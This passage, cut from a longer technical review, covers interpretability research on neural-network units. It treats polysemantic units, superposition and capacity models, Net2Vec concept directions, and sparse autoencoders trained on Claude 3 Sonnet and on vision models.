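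Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective units in the early and middle layers are left over from a short period when training depended on them. They suggest that the network behaves almost like a linear one at first, so later layers can directly use class information from earlier layers. In support, they found that early and late layers represented the pictures much more similarly in the first epochs than afterwards.

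That explanation is still speculative. The penalty was also very strong, and with α at −1 its starting time made little difference. The experiment shows that a network can fail to learn well if training heavily suppresses selectivity from the start, but it doesn't show that the selective units themselves help the network learn. A strong extra term in the loss could also disrupt early training in other ways. When the researchers removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks took more than 20 epochs to recover.

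### Giving each class its own group of units

A designer can assign units to classes instead of waiting to see which ones become selective. Fixed classifier weights can do this in the last layer, as described in the earlier section on single units. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more recent method that does it in several layers.

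The GCFF method builds on Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer separately instead of passing an error signal back from the output. GCFF divides the units of every layer into equal groups, one for each class. An input activates only the group for its class, and the groups share no weights. Training adds the vectors of two inputs and adjusts each layer so that its average squared activation is high if both inputs come from the same class and low otherwise.

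Tang and colleagues applied a three-layer version to picture representations from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. For ImageNet, they merged the thousand classes into about 300 broader categories and gave each category its own group of units. They intended the units in a group to respond to differences between members of the category, such as breeds of dog.

Some units did respond to a specific object, such as one in the first layer that responded to eggnog. But a unit in the second layer responded to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, which all have separate labels in ImageNet. One in the third layer responded to pictures with water in the background, whatever was in the foreground. Assigning a unit to a category during training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will respond only to that category.

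To measure how consistent the units were, the researchers used a language model to describe what the 20 pictures that activated each unit most strongly had in common. Two language models then checked whether the description fitted each picture's caption, and both marked it as a match in about 83% of cases. But the researchers had first selected units whose top pictures resembled each other, so the figure doesn't describe a typical unit. It also doesn't measure how the units respond to pictures outside the top 20.

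They also trained complete classifiers with GCFF. The table compares the test accuracy, in per cent, of GCFF, ordinary training, and SCFF, an earlier forward-forward method without class groups.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.8 | 87.9 | 91.7 | 65.9 |
| SCFF | 98.2 | 74.9 | 66.7 | 48.7 |
| GCFF | 98.4 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 49.9 |

GCFF is much less accurate than ordinary training on every dataset tested except MNIST. The gap probably comes from training each layer separately rather than from the class groups, since SCFF has no class groups and is slightly less accurate than GCFF.

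## Why one unit responds to several concepts

A unit that several classes share may still respond to a single concept, such as a wheel. Other units respond to things with no obvious connection. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check for a hidden similarity, they generated pictures that activate the unit as strongly as possible. The pictures contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than one pattern common to all three.

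Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, found similar cases among the last-layer features of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet:

| Unit | Some of its strongest pictures | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | lipstick | wild boars |
| 1381 | printed letters | orcas |
| 916 | two dogs | bird wings |
| 915 | badgers | ketchup and mustard on hot dogs |

The layer has 2,048 units for a thousand classes, so the number of classes does not force these units to be shared. For some other units in the same layer, the pictures that produce the strongest responses come largely from one class, such as custard apples or lacewings.

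Language models also have units that respond to several concepts. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2020 in which the units examined in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

### How researchers find these units

Dreyer and colleagues searched for polysemantic units in three steps:

1. For each unit, they took the 100 test pictures that activated it most strongly and cropped each one to the part that mattered to the unit.
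2. They used CLIP to turn each crop into a vector, so that similar-looking crops had similar vectors.
3. They split the vectors into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering method, and subtracted the average distance within groups from the average distance between them.

A large difference between the average distance across the two groups and the average distance within them suggests that the unit responds to two concepts, but k-means always returns two groups, even if there is only one concept. If the crops were spread evenly along a line of length 1, k-means would cut the line in the middle. The average distance would be 0.5 between the groups and about 0.17 within them, a difference of 0.33 without any gap in the data. The measure is therefore better for ranking units than for counting polysemantic ones.

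For most units in the ResNet50, splitting the pictures gave groups whose pictures looked more alike. The improvement was larger for "a few hundred" units, which Dreyer and colleagues took as a sign that these were more polysemantic. Yet they judged three of five randomly chosen units polysemantic, so the proportion depends on the threshold for calling a unit polysemantic.

Looking only at the strongest activations can hide a second meaning. Suppose a unit's activation averages 10 on cats and 7 on cars, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, and the data contain 1,000 pictures of each. The top 100 cat activations all exceed about 11.3. A car's activation would have to be 4.3 standard deviations above the car average to reach that level, so the top 100 pictures would almost certainly all be cats. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language, where the words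 that activate a unit most strongly have more in common than those that activate it weakly. Sampling pictures from the whole range of activations would reveal the cars.

The pictures that activate a unit most strongly can also make a second meaning seem more important than it is. Dreyer and colleagues examined a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, but some of its top pictures also contain airplanes or boats. Without cropping, the unit could appear to have several meanings. Dreyer and colleagues also ranked pictures by the highest activation at any position, whereas a ResNet50's final classifier uses the average over positions. A small patch can therefore put a picture in the top 100 while adding little to the class scores.

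Overlap between classes is even weaker evidence. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) lists the 30% of GPT-2's units with the highest activations for each class of text, and counts a unit as polysemantic if it is on more than one list. For IMDB, a set of positive and negative film reviews, the two lists overlapped by more than 60%. But two random lists would overlap by 30%, and any unit that responds to film reviews in general would be on both.

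In language models, a unit that seems to respond to both riverbanks and financial banks may only be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of polysemanticity have overlooked this.

### One broad concept or two?

A unit that responds to dogs and wolves might represent two concepts or just one, such as "dog-like animal". Olah and colleagues call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several cases, and polysemantic only if the cases are unrelated. For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate series of units, then combines their outputs in a multifaceted unit that represents one concept, a dog head facing either way.

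Descriptions of the pictures a unit responds to don't settle whether it responds to one property or several concepts. Dreyer and colleagues describe unit 1506 as responding to white spots on dark round objects and on bird wings. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the same unit as responding to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. The first description suggests a common property, while the second suggests three unrelated objects.

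A better test is to state the proposed common property in advance and then separate it from the objects that usually have it. Unit 271 responds to toy windmills and dog ears. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that it detects triangles, although CLIP puts the two kinds of picture in different groups. The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test picture | If the unit detects triangles | If it detects dogs and toy windmills |
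|---|---|---|
| Dog with pointed ears | active | active |
| Plain triangle | active | inactive |
| Dog with floppy ears and no other triangles | inactive | active |
| Toy windmill with round blades | inactive | active |

Only the first row resembles the pictures that led to the question, and it can't distinguish the explanations. The other three can.

For dogs and wolves, the corresponding pictures would show coyotes and jackals, which are dog-like but neither dogs nor wolves. If these pictures activate the unit as strongly as pictures of dogs and wolves do, the unit probably represents the broader concept "dog-like animal". If they don't, that description is wrong, though another property common to dogs and wolves might still fit. The test can reject a proposed property but can't rule out one that nobody has thought of.

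Evidence that a unit detects one concept cannot rule out every other response. Olah and colleagues offer seven kinds of evidence that certain units detect curves, including artificial test pictures and the weights that connect the units to neighbouring layers, but they accept that something rare might also activate those units.

### Splitting a unit by its inputs

If a unit has two unrelated meanings, different units in the layer below probably activate it in each case. The PURE method uses this to divide a unit into "virtual" units. For each of the 100 strongest pictures, it calculates how much each lower unit i contributes to the activation of unit k:

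R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i.

A_i is the lower unit's activation, and the derivative measures how much A_k changes when A_i changes slightly. If unit k adds up its weighted inputs and is active, the derivative is the weight from unit i to unit k, so R_i is that weight times A_i.

Suppose four lower units detect fur, snouts, gloss and red. A picture of a boar might produce contributions to unit k of (3, 2, 0, 0), and a picture of a lipstick (0, 0, 3, 2). Both add up to 5, so unit k has the same activation for both pictures, even though the contributions come from different lower units. PURE sorts the contributions from many pictures into groups with k-means and treats each group as a virtual unit. It assigns a new picture to the group whose average contributions are closest to the picture's own.

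Dreyer and colleagues compared PURE with an earlier method that groups pictures by the activations of all units in the same layer as unit k. In ResNets with 34, 50 and 101 layers, and with two to five groups per unit, PURE produced groups that CLIP separated more clearly. This is probably because a layer's activations reflect everything in a picture, including the airplanes above the vegetation, while the contributions PURE uses reflect only what matters to unit k. PURE did almost as well as grouping the cropped pictures directly with DINOv2, another large vision network.

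This evidence uses CLIP in place of human judgement, but CLIP can separate pictures that may share a concept, as it did for unit 271. The number of groups is also fixed in advance, and two are too few for a unit such as 141, which appears to have three meanings. PURE could also split the dog-head unit into left-facing and right-facing heads, because a unit can receive different inputs for the same concept.

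The virtual units describe how a response arises, but the rest of the network can't use them. The final classifier receives one number from unit 1929, whether the picture shows a boar or a lipstick, so it needs other units to distinguish the two.

### Superposition: rare concepts share units

A classifier may represent parts, textures and backgrounds as well as classes, so concepts can outnumber units even when classes don't. Elhage and colleagues used a toy model to study when superposition is worthwhile. The input x is a list of n numbers, one per concept. Each is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list into fewer than n units and tries to reconstruct it:

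h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance of concept i.

The simplest case has one unit and two concepts of importance 1. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a concept is present. The model has two main options:

- **Give the unit to one concept.** With h = x₁, the model reconstructs the first concept perfectly. Its best guess for the second is always the average, p/2, which gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4.
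- **Share the unit.** With h = x₁ − x₂ and no bias, a positive activation indicates the first concept and a negative one the second. If only one is present, the ReLU removes the false signal for the other, and the reconstruction is perfect. If both are present, they partly cancel, and the error for each equals the smaller of the two values. The expected loss is p²/3.

| Probability that a concept is present | Expected loss with one concept | Expected loss with sharing |
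|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing a unit between two concepts is better than ignoring one of them whenever p is below 4/7. Ignoring a concept adds error every time it occurs, while sharing adds error only when both concepts occur together. If each concept appears in one picture in a hundred, independently of the other, both appear in only one picture in ten thousand.

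The same trade-off applies to larger models. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five concepts and two units. When every concept was always present, the model represented the two most important at right angles and did not represent the other three. At a sparsity of 80%, it represented four concepts as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five as the corners of a pentagon. The cosine between the directions of neighbouring corners is 0.31, so each concept produces a weak false signal for its neighbours. A negative bias can remove these signals, but it also makes the model underestimate concepts that are present.

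The units in this model can take negative values, unlike ReLU units. When ReLU units share concepts, the network has to use several units together to tell the concepts apart. Olah and colleagues found what looks like an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a unit for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such unit and spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing isn't a failure to distinguish them. Olah and colleagues believe that the mixing saves units for more important tasks and works because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

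### Capacity: which concepts share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out how a network should divide limited space among concepts of different importance. They define the capacity of concept i as

C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²,

where W_i is the direction that represents it. Capacity is 1 if the direction is at right angles to all others and 0 if the network ignores the concept. In an opposite pair, each concept has a capacity of 1/2, and in a pentagon 2/5. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of units.

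At the optimum, giving a little more capacity to any of the concepts that share dimensions would lower the loss by the same amount. If the reduction were larger for one concept than for another, moving capacity to it would lower the loss further. A concept gets a full dimension if, even with a full dimension, extra capacity would lower the loss more for it than for the concepts that share, and it gets none if even the first small amount would lower the loss less.

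Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a model whose units square their inputs. The solution depends on the importance v_i of each concept and on the kurtosis k, which is high when a quantity is usually near zero but occasionally large. If k is above 3, the best capacity is

C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3))·v_i/λ − 2/(k − 3),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. The number λ is chosen so that the capacities add up to the number of units. Here is the result for two units and four concepts:

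| Importance of concept | Capacity if k = 5 | Capacity if k = 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 |

The most important concept gets a full dimension, and the others either share a dimension or are not represented. If each concept is present with probability p, always at the same strength but with either sign, k is 1/p. The two columns then correspond to concepts present in 20% and about 9% of inputs. When concepts are rarer, it becomes worthwhile to represent the fourth one as well. If k is 3 or less, no concepts share a dimension, and the model represents only the two most important ones.

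As with collapsed features, rotating the directions doesn't change this model's output, so a concept with a full dimension (a capacity of 1) could still be spread over both units.

### Sharing by chance

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that units can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every concept. A network's weights are random before training, so one unit will happen to respond to a given concept slightly more than the others. Training strengthens this response. If training also favours having few active units, that unit can become the only one representing the concept. The same unit can end up representing several concepts in this way, because it may happen to start with the strongest response to each of them.

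If n concepts each settle on one of m units at random, any two choose the same unit with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m).

If each of 100 concepts is assigned at random to one of 1,000 units, the expected number of concept pairs that share a unit is 4,950/1,000, or about five, even though giving every concept its own unit would leave 900 units free. The expected number falls below one only with more than 4,950 units.

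In a model like that of Elhage and colleagues, two concepts that activate the same unit with the same sign produce false signals for each other, and training can separate them. If their signs are opposite, the ReLU removes the false signals, so there is little pressure to separate the concepts unless they often occur together. With random signs, about half of the pairs that share a unit have opposite signs.

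*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides related evidence that the starting point of training affects whether units respond to several concepts. Models whose units started with a negative average bias were about as monosemantic as the best model trained with a penalty on activations, and had a lower loss. Polysemantic units were therefore not necessary for good performance in these models.

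Chance and superposition should respond differently to changes in the network. Adding units relieves the shortage of units that causes superposition, but chance collisions decline only in proportion to 1/m. Retraining from new random weights should also change which concepts collide by chance. Bereska and Gavves mention noise during training, such as randomly switching units off, as another possible cause, because it encourages a network to store the same information in several units.

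### What theory has established

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define concepts as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified type can read back each concept accurately enough. Whether concepts meet this definition can depend on the type of decoder. When two rare concepts share one unit, as in the example above, a ReLU decoder can recover both almost perfectly, while a linear decoder can't explain more than half of the variance of either.

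*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how many concepts can be present at once before a ReLU decoder confuses them, assuming each concept is either present or absent. With d units, n possible concepts and suitably spread directions, the decoder will very probably identify a random set of up to about d/log n concepts. Success is guaranteed for every possible set only up to about √d concepts. For 2,048 units and 100,000 possible concepts, these limits are roughly 180 and 45, ignoring constant factors that the theory leaves open or that depend on the directions.

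*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes concepts that share dimensions only to save space from those that share them because they are related. For example, the days of the week may lie on a circle that represents their order, and treating each day as a separate concept would lose that information. However, the paper's proofs about how such groups form apply to toy models.

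These results take the concepts as given and assume that a layer's activations are sums of the concepts' directions. In a trained network, researchers don't know the full list of concepts or their directions and have to estimate both, for example with sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

A polysemantic unit isn't enough to establish superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that such units also appear when the concepts' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units. The responses of unit 1929 could therefore come from superposition, rotated directions or a chance collision.

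## Combinations of units as the thing to interpret

A direction that combines several units can separate boars from lipsticks, which unit 1929 can't do alone, and may be easier to interpret than any unit in it. But a layer has infinitely many directions, so anyone who wants to interpret directions instead of units needs a way to choose them and a reason to think the chosen ones are clearer.

### Units against random directions

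Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned whether single units have any special meaning. They searched pictures not used in training for those that most strongly activated each unit they examined, then did the same for random directions. In networks trained on MNIST digits and in AlexNet, the top pictures for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit, though the researchers judged this by eye and gave no score. They concluded that meaning lies in a layer's activations as a whole and not in single units.

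The rotation test described in the first section, in which 80% of the distinct concept detectors disappeared, led Bau and colleagues to the opposite conclusion. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two AlexNets, one trained to recognise places and one to recognise objects. Both networks lost many detectors. To check that the rotated activations were still useful, the researchers retrained the later layers of the places network from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

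The detector counts depend on imperfect automatic labels. When people looked at the top pictures for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. But labeling errors affect the counts both before and after rotation, so they are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The two findings are compatible because they rest on different measurements. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the strongest activations, while Network Dissection compares a unit's active regions with a concept's regions over the whole data set. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the pictures that most strongly activate a random direction consistently contain heads, but the direction matches heads less well over the whole data set than the best single unit.

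Suppose a collapsed layer has three classes, cats, cars and trees, with means (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The direction (0.7, 0.6, −0.4) then gives 0.7 for every cat picture, 0.6 for every car and −0.4 for every tree. The pictures with the highest values are all cats, so the direction looks like a cat detector, but it responds almost as strongly to cars. Under exact collapse, almost any random direction has top pictures from a single class. This may partly explain why some random directions in the MNIST network picked out mostly one digit.

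Both experiments compared units with random directions. Even if units are clearer than random directions, well-chosen directions could be clearer still.

### Net2Vec: fitting a direction to each concept

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) looked for the best direction for each of 1,189 concepts. They used the more than 60,000 labelled pictures from Network Dissection and mainly studied the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For 682 of the concepts, the labels show where in the picture the concept appears.

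One task was to mark a concept's region. The method compares the activation A_k of each unit k with its threshold T_k from Network Dissection. At each position, the combination computes

M = σ(Σ_k w_k·[A_k > T_k]),

where the bracket is 1 if the unit is above its threshold and 0 if not, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The method marks the position if M is above 1/2, which happens when the weighted sum is positive.

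Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a snout unit, 1 for a fur unit and −1.5 for a unit that responds to cat ears. A position with a snout and fur gets a sum of 3, so the method marks it. A position with fur and cat ears gets −0.5, so the method doesn't mark it, although the fur unit alone would mark both positions.

Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights from training images and scored the weighted combination of units on separate validation images, using Network Dissection's measure of overlap. They also chose the best single unit on the training images and scored it on the validation images.

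The other task was to decide whether a picture contains the concept anywhere. For this, they averaged each unit's activation over all positions and trained a linear classifier on the averages. They tested it on equal numbers of pictures with and without the concept.

On average, combinations did better than the best single unit on both tasks, starting in the first layer. Combining units raised the scores for marking regions about two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in self-supervised networks. The table shows the share of concepts in AlexNet for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit.

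| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the region | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Deciding whether the concept is present | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights and trained again. The last convolutional layer has 256 units. About 15 were enough to decide whether a concept was present for scenes, and 50 for most other kinds of concept. Performance at marking regions peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

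They also counted how many concepts each unit was the best detector for. In the first layer, about 15% of units were best for at least 20 concepts when marking where a concept appeared, and for at least 30 when deciding whether it was present. In most layers, many other units were not the best detector for any concept.

These counts are weaker evidence of sharing than they seem. The first layer has about 64 units for 682 marked concepts, so the average must be nearly 11 concepts per unit, even if no unit detects its concepts well. Several labels can also reflect one underlying concept. For example, a unit in the last convolutional layer that helps mark sheep, horses and cows appears to respond to farm animals' torsos.

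Scoring each picture separately gives better evidence that single units are incomplete. For many pictures of dogs or trains, the best single unit marked none of the right region, often because its activation never rose above its threshold. The monarch butterfly units in AlexNet similarly missed most of their class. The fitted combinations gave useful results even on many of the pictures where they did relatively badly.

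In the last convolutional layer, units that were better at marking a concept on their own also tended to have larger weights in the combination. This relationship was statistically significant for 82% of concepts.

### Is the comparison fair?

A single unit is itself a combination, with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on all others. The best combination therefore can't do worse than the best unit on the pictures used for fitting. A combination also has hundreds of adjustable weights, which could fit accidental patterns in those pictures.

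Testing on new pictures largely answers this objection, because accidental patterns don't help there. Combinations still overfit when data were scarce. Of 133 concepts for which the combination in the last convolutional layer was worse at deciding whether the concept was present, 103 had at most 20 training pictures. When marking regions, combinations mostly failed on concepts that had few training pictures or covered less than 1% of a picture.

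Combinations of 8 units were enough for the best results on parts and materials, even though they have far less freedom than combinations of 256. The advantage of combinations therefore doesn't depend on having hundreds of weights.

Neither comparison shows whether concepts align with single units more than with other directions. A linear classifier can undo any rotation of the activations, so it can detect a concept equally well after a rotation that destroys most of the single-unit detectors, though the number of units it needs may change. If a concept's weights pointed in a random direction, the 15 largest of 256 would account for only about a third of the sum of squared weights. Fifteen units were enough for scenes, which suggests that the units are at least partly aligned with concepts, but repeating the test on rotated activations would show this more directly.

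A successful combination fitted with labels shows that the layer contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses it or that the concept has just one direction. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fitted a separate direction for each picture instead of one for the whole data set. In six networks, including vision transformers, they found that some concepts split into several clusters, such as nearby and distant cars. The directions for different concepts, such as cars, buses and trucks, also overlapped. They report that fitting one direction to as few as 50 to 100 pictures averages out the smaller clusters.

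### Sparse autoencoders

Net2Vec can find only concepts that someone has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels by learning to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large set. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the approach to work in the 1990s by Olshausen and Field, who represented natural images as sums of a few patterns from a large learned set. The learned patterns resembled those that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to.

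Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use a common version. Given a layer's activations x, the encoder computes how active each direction i is:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i).

The decoder then adds up the directions d_i to reconstruct the activations:

x̂ = a + Σ_i f_i d_i.

Training adjusts the vectors e_i and d_i and the biases a and b_i to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i‖d_i‖.

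The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which favours reconstructing each input from few directions. It includes the length of d_i because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making f_i small and d_i long.

Layer D from the first section gives a small example. Leaving out its idle fourth unit, its activations are (1, 1, 0) for cat, (0, 1, 1) for car and (1, 0, 1) for tree. Suppose an autoencoder uses these three vectors as its directions and has no biases. Its encoder can compute

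- f₁ = ReLU((x₁ + x₂ − x₃)/2),
- f₂ = ReLU((−x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2),
- f₃ = ReLU((x₁ − x₂ + x₃)/2).

A cat picture then gives (1, 0, 0), a car (0, 1, 0) and a tree (0, 0, 1). Each direction stands for a single class, although no unit does. A picture with both a cat and a car would ideally have activations of (1, 2, 1), and the encoder correctly turns these into (1, 1, 0).

An autoencoder could also reconstruct the layer perfectly by copying each unit, but every picture would then have two active directions of length 1, for a penalty of 2λ. With the class directions, each picture has only one active direction, of length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favours the class directions, even though training never uses the labels.

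The penalty also makes f₁ slightly too small for a cat, because reducing f₁ a little lowers the penalty more than it raises the reconstruction error. If λ is 0.1, the best value is about 0.96 instead of 1. Some autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K most active directions.

### Directions in Claude 3 Sonnet and in vision models

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in March 2024. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions. Their input came from the middle of the model's residual stream, a running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. In each autoencoder, fewer than 300 directions were active at a time on average, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in that input.

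One direction responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responded to many kinds of error in computer code, including misspelt variable names and division by zero. It responded to a misspelling in Python, C and Scheme programs but not to one in ordinary English.

The researchers also tested whether the model uses these directions. When they set the code-error direction to a high value on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they set it to a strongly negative value on a faulty program, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake. Net2Vec's scores can't provide this kind of evidence. However, such extreme values, like those in some ablations, may not occur naturally.

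To compare directions with units, the researchers randomly sampled directions from the smallest autoencoder and looked for similar units in all earlier layers. For 82% of the directions, no unit had a correlation above 0.3. They then inspected 50 random units and 50 random directions and found the units much harder to interpret, because they typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

An automatic test gave the same result. A larger model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote explanations for 100 units and 100 directions and used them to predict activations it had not yet seen. Its predictions were significantly better for the directions on average. However, the units came from the layers that feed the residual stream, while the directions came from the stream itself, so the comparison does not separate the effect of choosing directions from the effect of looking at a different part of the network.

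In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured class consistency, the share of activating pictures that come from the most frequent class, in ResNet-18 networks trained without labels. With a sparse autoencoder, average consistency rose from 1.0% to 7.2% on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, and from 1.0% to 3.1% on CIFAR-100.

With a hundred equally large classes, the lowest possible score is 1%, which is what a unit gets if it is even slightly active on every picture. The autoencoder sets most activations to exactly zero, which can raise the score even if the strongest responses don't become more consistent. A score of 7.2% is also far from a correspondence with single classes, since a direction that responds equally to all pictures of 14 classes would score about the same. Such a direction could still be monosemantic if those classes share a part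 or texture.

### What people can recognise

The simplest way to measure interpretability with people is to ask for their judgement. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no specialist knowledge each spent about two hours looking at pictures for units and for autoencoder directions, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. But a person can find a set of pictures coherent without knowing what else would activate the unit or direction.

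A more demanding task tests whether people can predict a unit's response. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes one in which participants see nine pictures that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then choose which of two new pictures activates it strongly, so guessing gives a score of 50%.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) points out that participants can sometimes solve this task by elimination, without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating pictures show corn and one of the two new pictures does too, participants can choose the other. The paper therefore describes a control that replaces the strongly activating pictures with uninformative ones. If the task measured only understanding, accuracy would then fall to 50%. Any comparison of units with directions needs a similar control,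 because choosing by elimination could make both look equally clear or favour one of them.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) reports that, in a 2023 study by Klindt and colleagues, combinations of units captured coherent concepts better on average than single units did. It also describes a 2012 experiment by Murphy and colleagues on word vectors, which represent the meaning of a word as a list of numbers. People's precision on an interpretability task was 46.33% for directions from singular value decomposition, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse patterns, and 92.33% for sparse, non-negative directions. Yet the two sets of directions predicted human behaviour and brain activity about equally well.

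This large effect fits the rotation test, where interpretability also changed much more than usefulness. But the word-vector experiment compared two kinds of learned direction with each other and did not compare directions with a network's units.

Because tests with people are slow, researchers also use automatic scores. For *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), online participants answered 1,000 questions about pictures that strongly activated different units. Their judgements of similarity agreed well with the paper's monosemanticity score. The score is therefore a reasonable substitute for human judgements of strongly activating pictures, but participants did not judge weakly activating ones, where second meanings are more likely to appear.

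### Split, missing and unstable directions

The directions an autoencoder learns depend on its size. Of three autoencoders trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one direction for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, so one autoencoder's directions are not a definitive list of the model's concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the new directions lay close to the original one and had related, more specific meanings. This suggests that the autoencoders describe the same region at different levels of detail.

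Even the largest autoencoder missed concepts, especially rare ones. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but the researchers found directions for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the autoencoder's directions were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so only about 12 million were in use. A concept had an even chance of having its own direction if it appeared about once in every 12 million tokens of the training text, or slightly less often. By this rule, an autoencoder would need about a billion working directions to have an even chance of representing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

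Templeton and colleagues reply that a concept without its own direction may still be represented. For example, one direction for "large city that is not a capital" and another for "in New York state" together identify New York City. This is a good defence of the reconstruction, but it weakens the claim that each direction captures a complete concept. Some concepts would require reading several directions together, just as some required reading several units together.

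Two training runs on the same activations might also produce different directions if several sets of directions give an equally low loss. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that the best set is unique, apart from the order of its directions, if there are as many directions as concepts and concepts almost never occur together. Their theory doesn't guarantee a unique set outside these conditions. If runs did vary, it would be risky to treat any one set as the one the network itself uses. Individual directions could still be meaningful, and researchers can test each one separately by changing its activation.

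### Labels that fit only strong activations

A label that fits a direction's strongest activations can fit its weak ones poorly. Templeton and colleagues tested this on four directions they had chosen for their simple meanings. For each direction, Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 texts matched the label. Texts that activated the direction strongly matched the label closely, but those that activated it less matched less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge direction also seemed to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks.

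The researchers reply that large activations matter most because they have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also reply that rounding weak activations down to zero can make directions more specific without greatly worsening the reconstruction. The second reply is stronger because it gives a way to check how much information the weak activations contain.

Neither reply covers the opposite error, in which a concept is present but its direction stays inactive. This is a failure of recall, which Templeton and colleagues say is hard to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every example, the bridge direction had the highest average activation.

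### When recovery is impossible

Cui and colleagues studied whether a sparse autoencoder can in theory recover the original concepts. They assume that a layer's activations are a weighted sum of concepts and that concepts in superposition point in opposite directions or form regular polygons. Their autoencoder has no biases or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding.

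In one of their examples, three concepts have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the layer has only two units. Unit 1 stores the first concept, and unit 2 stores the second minus the third, so the activations are (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears to be absent.

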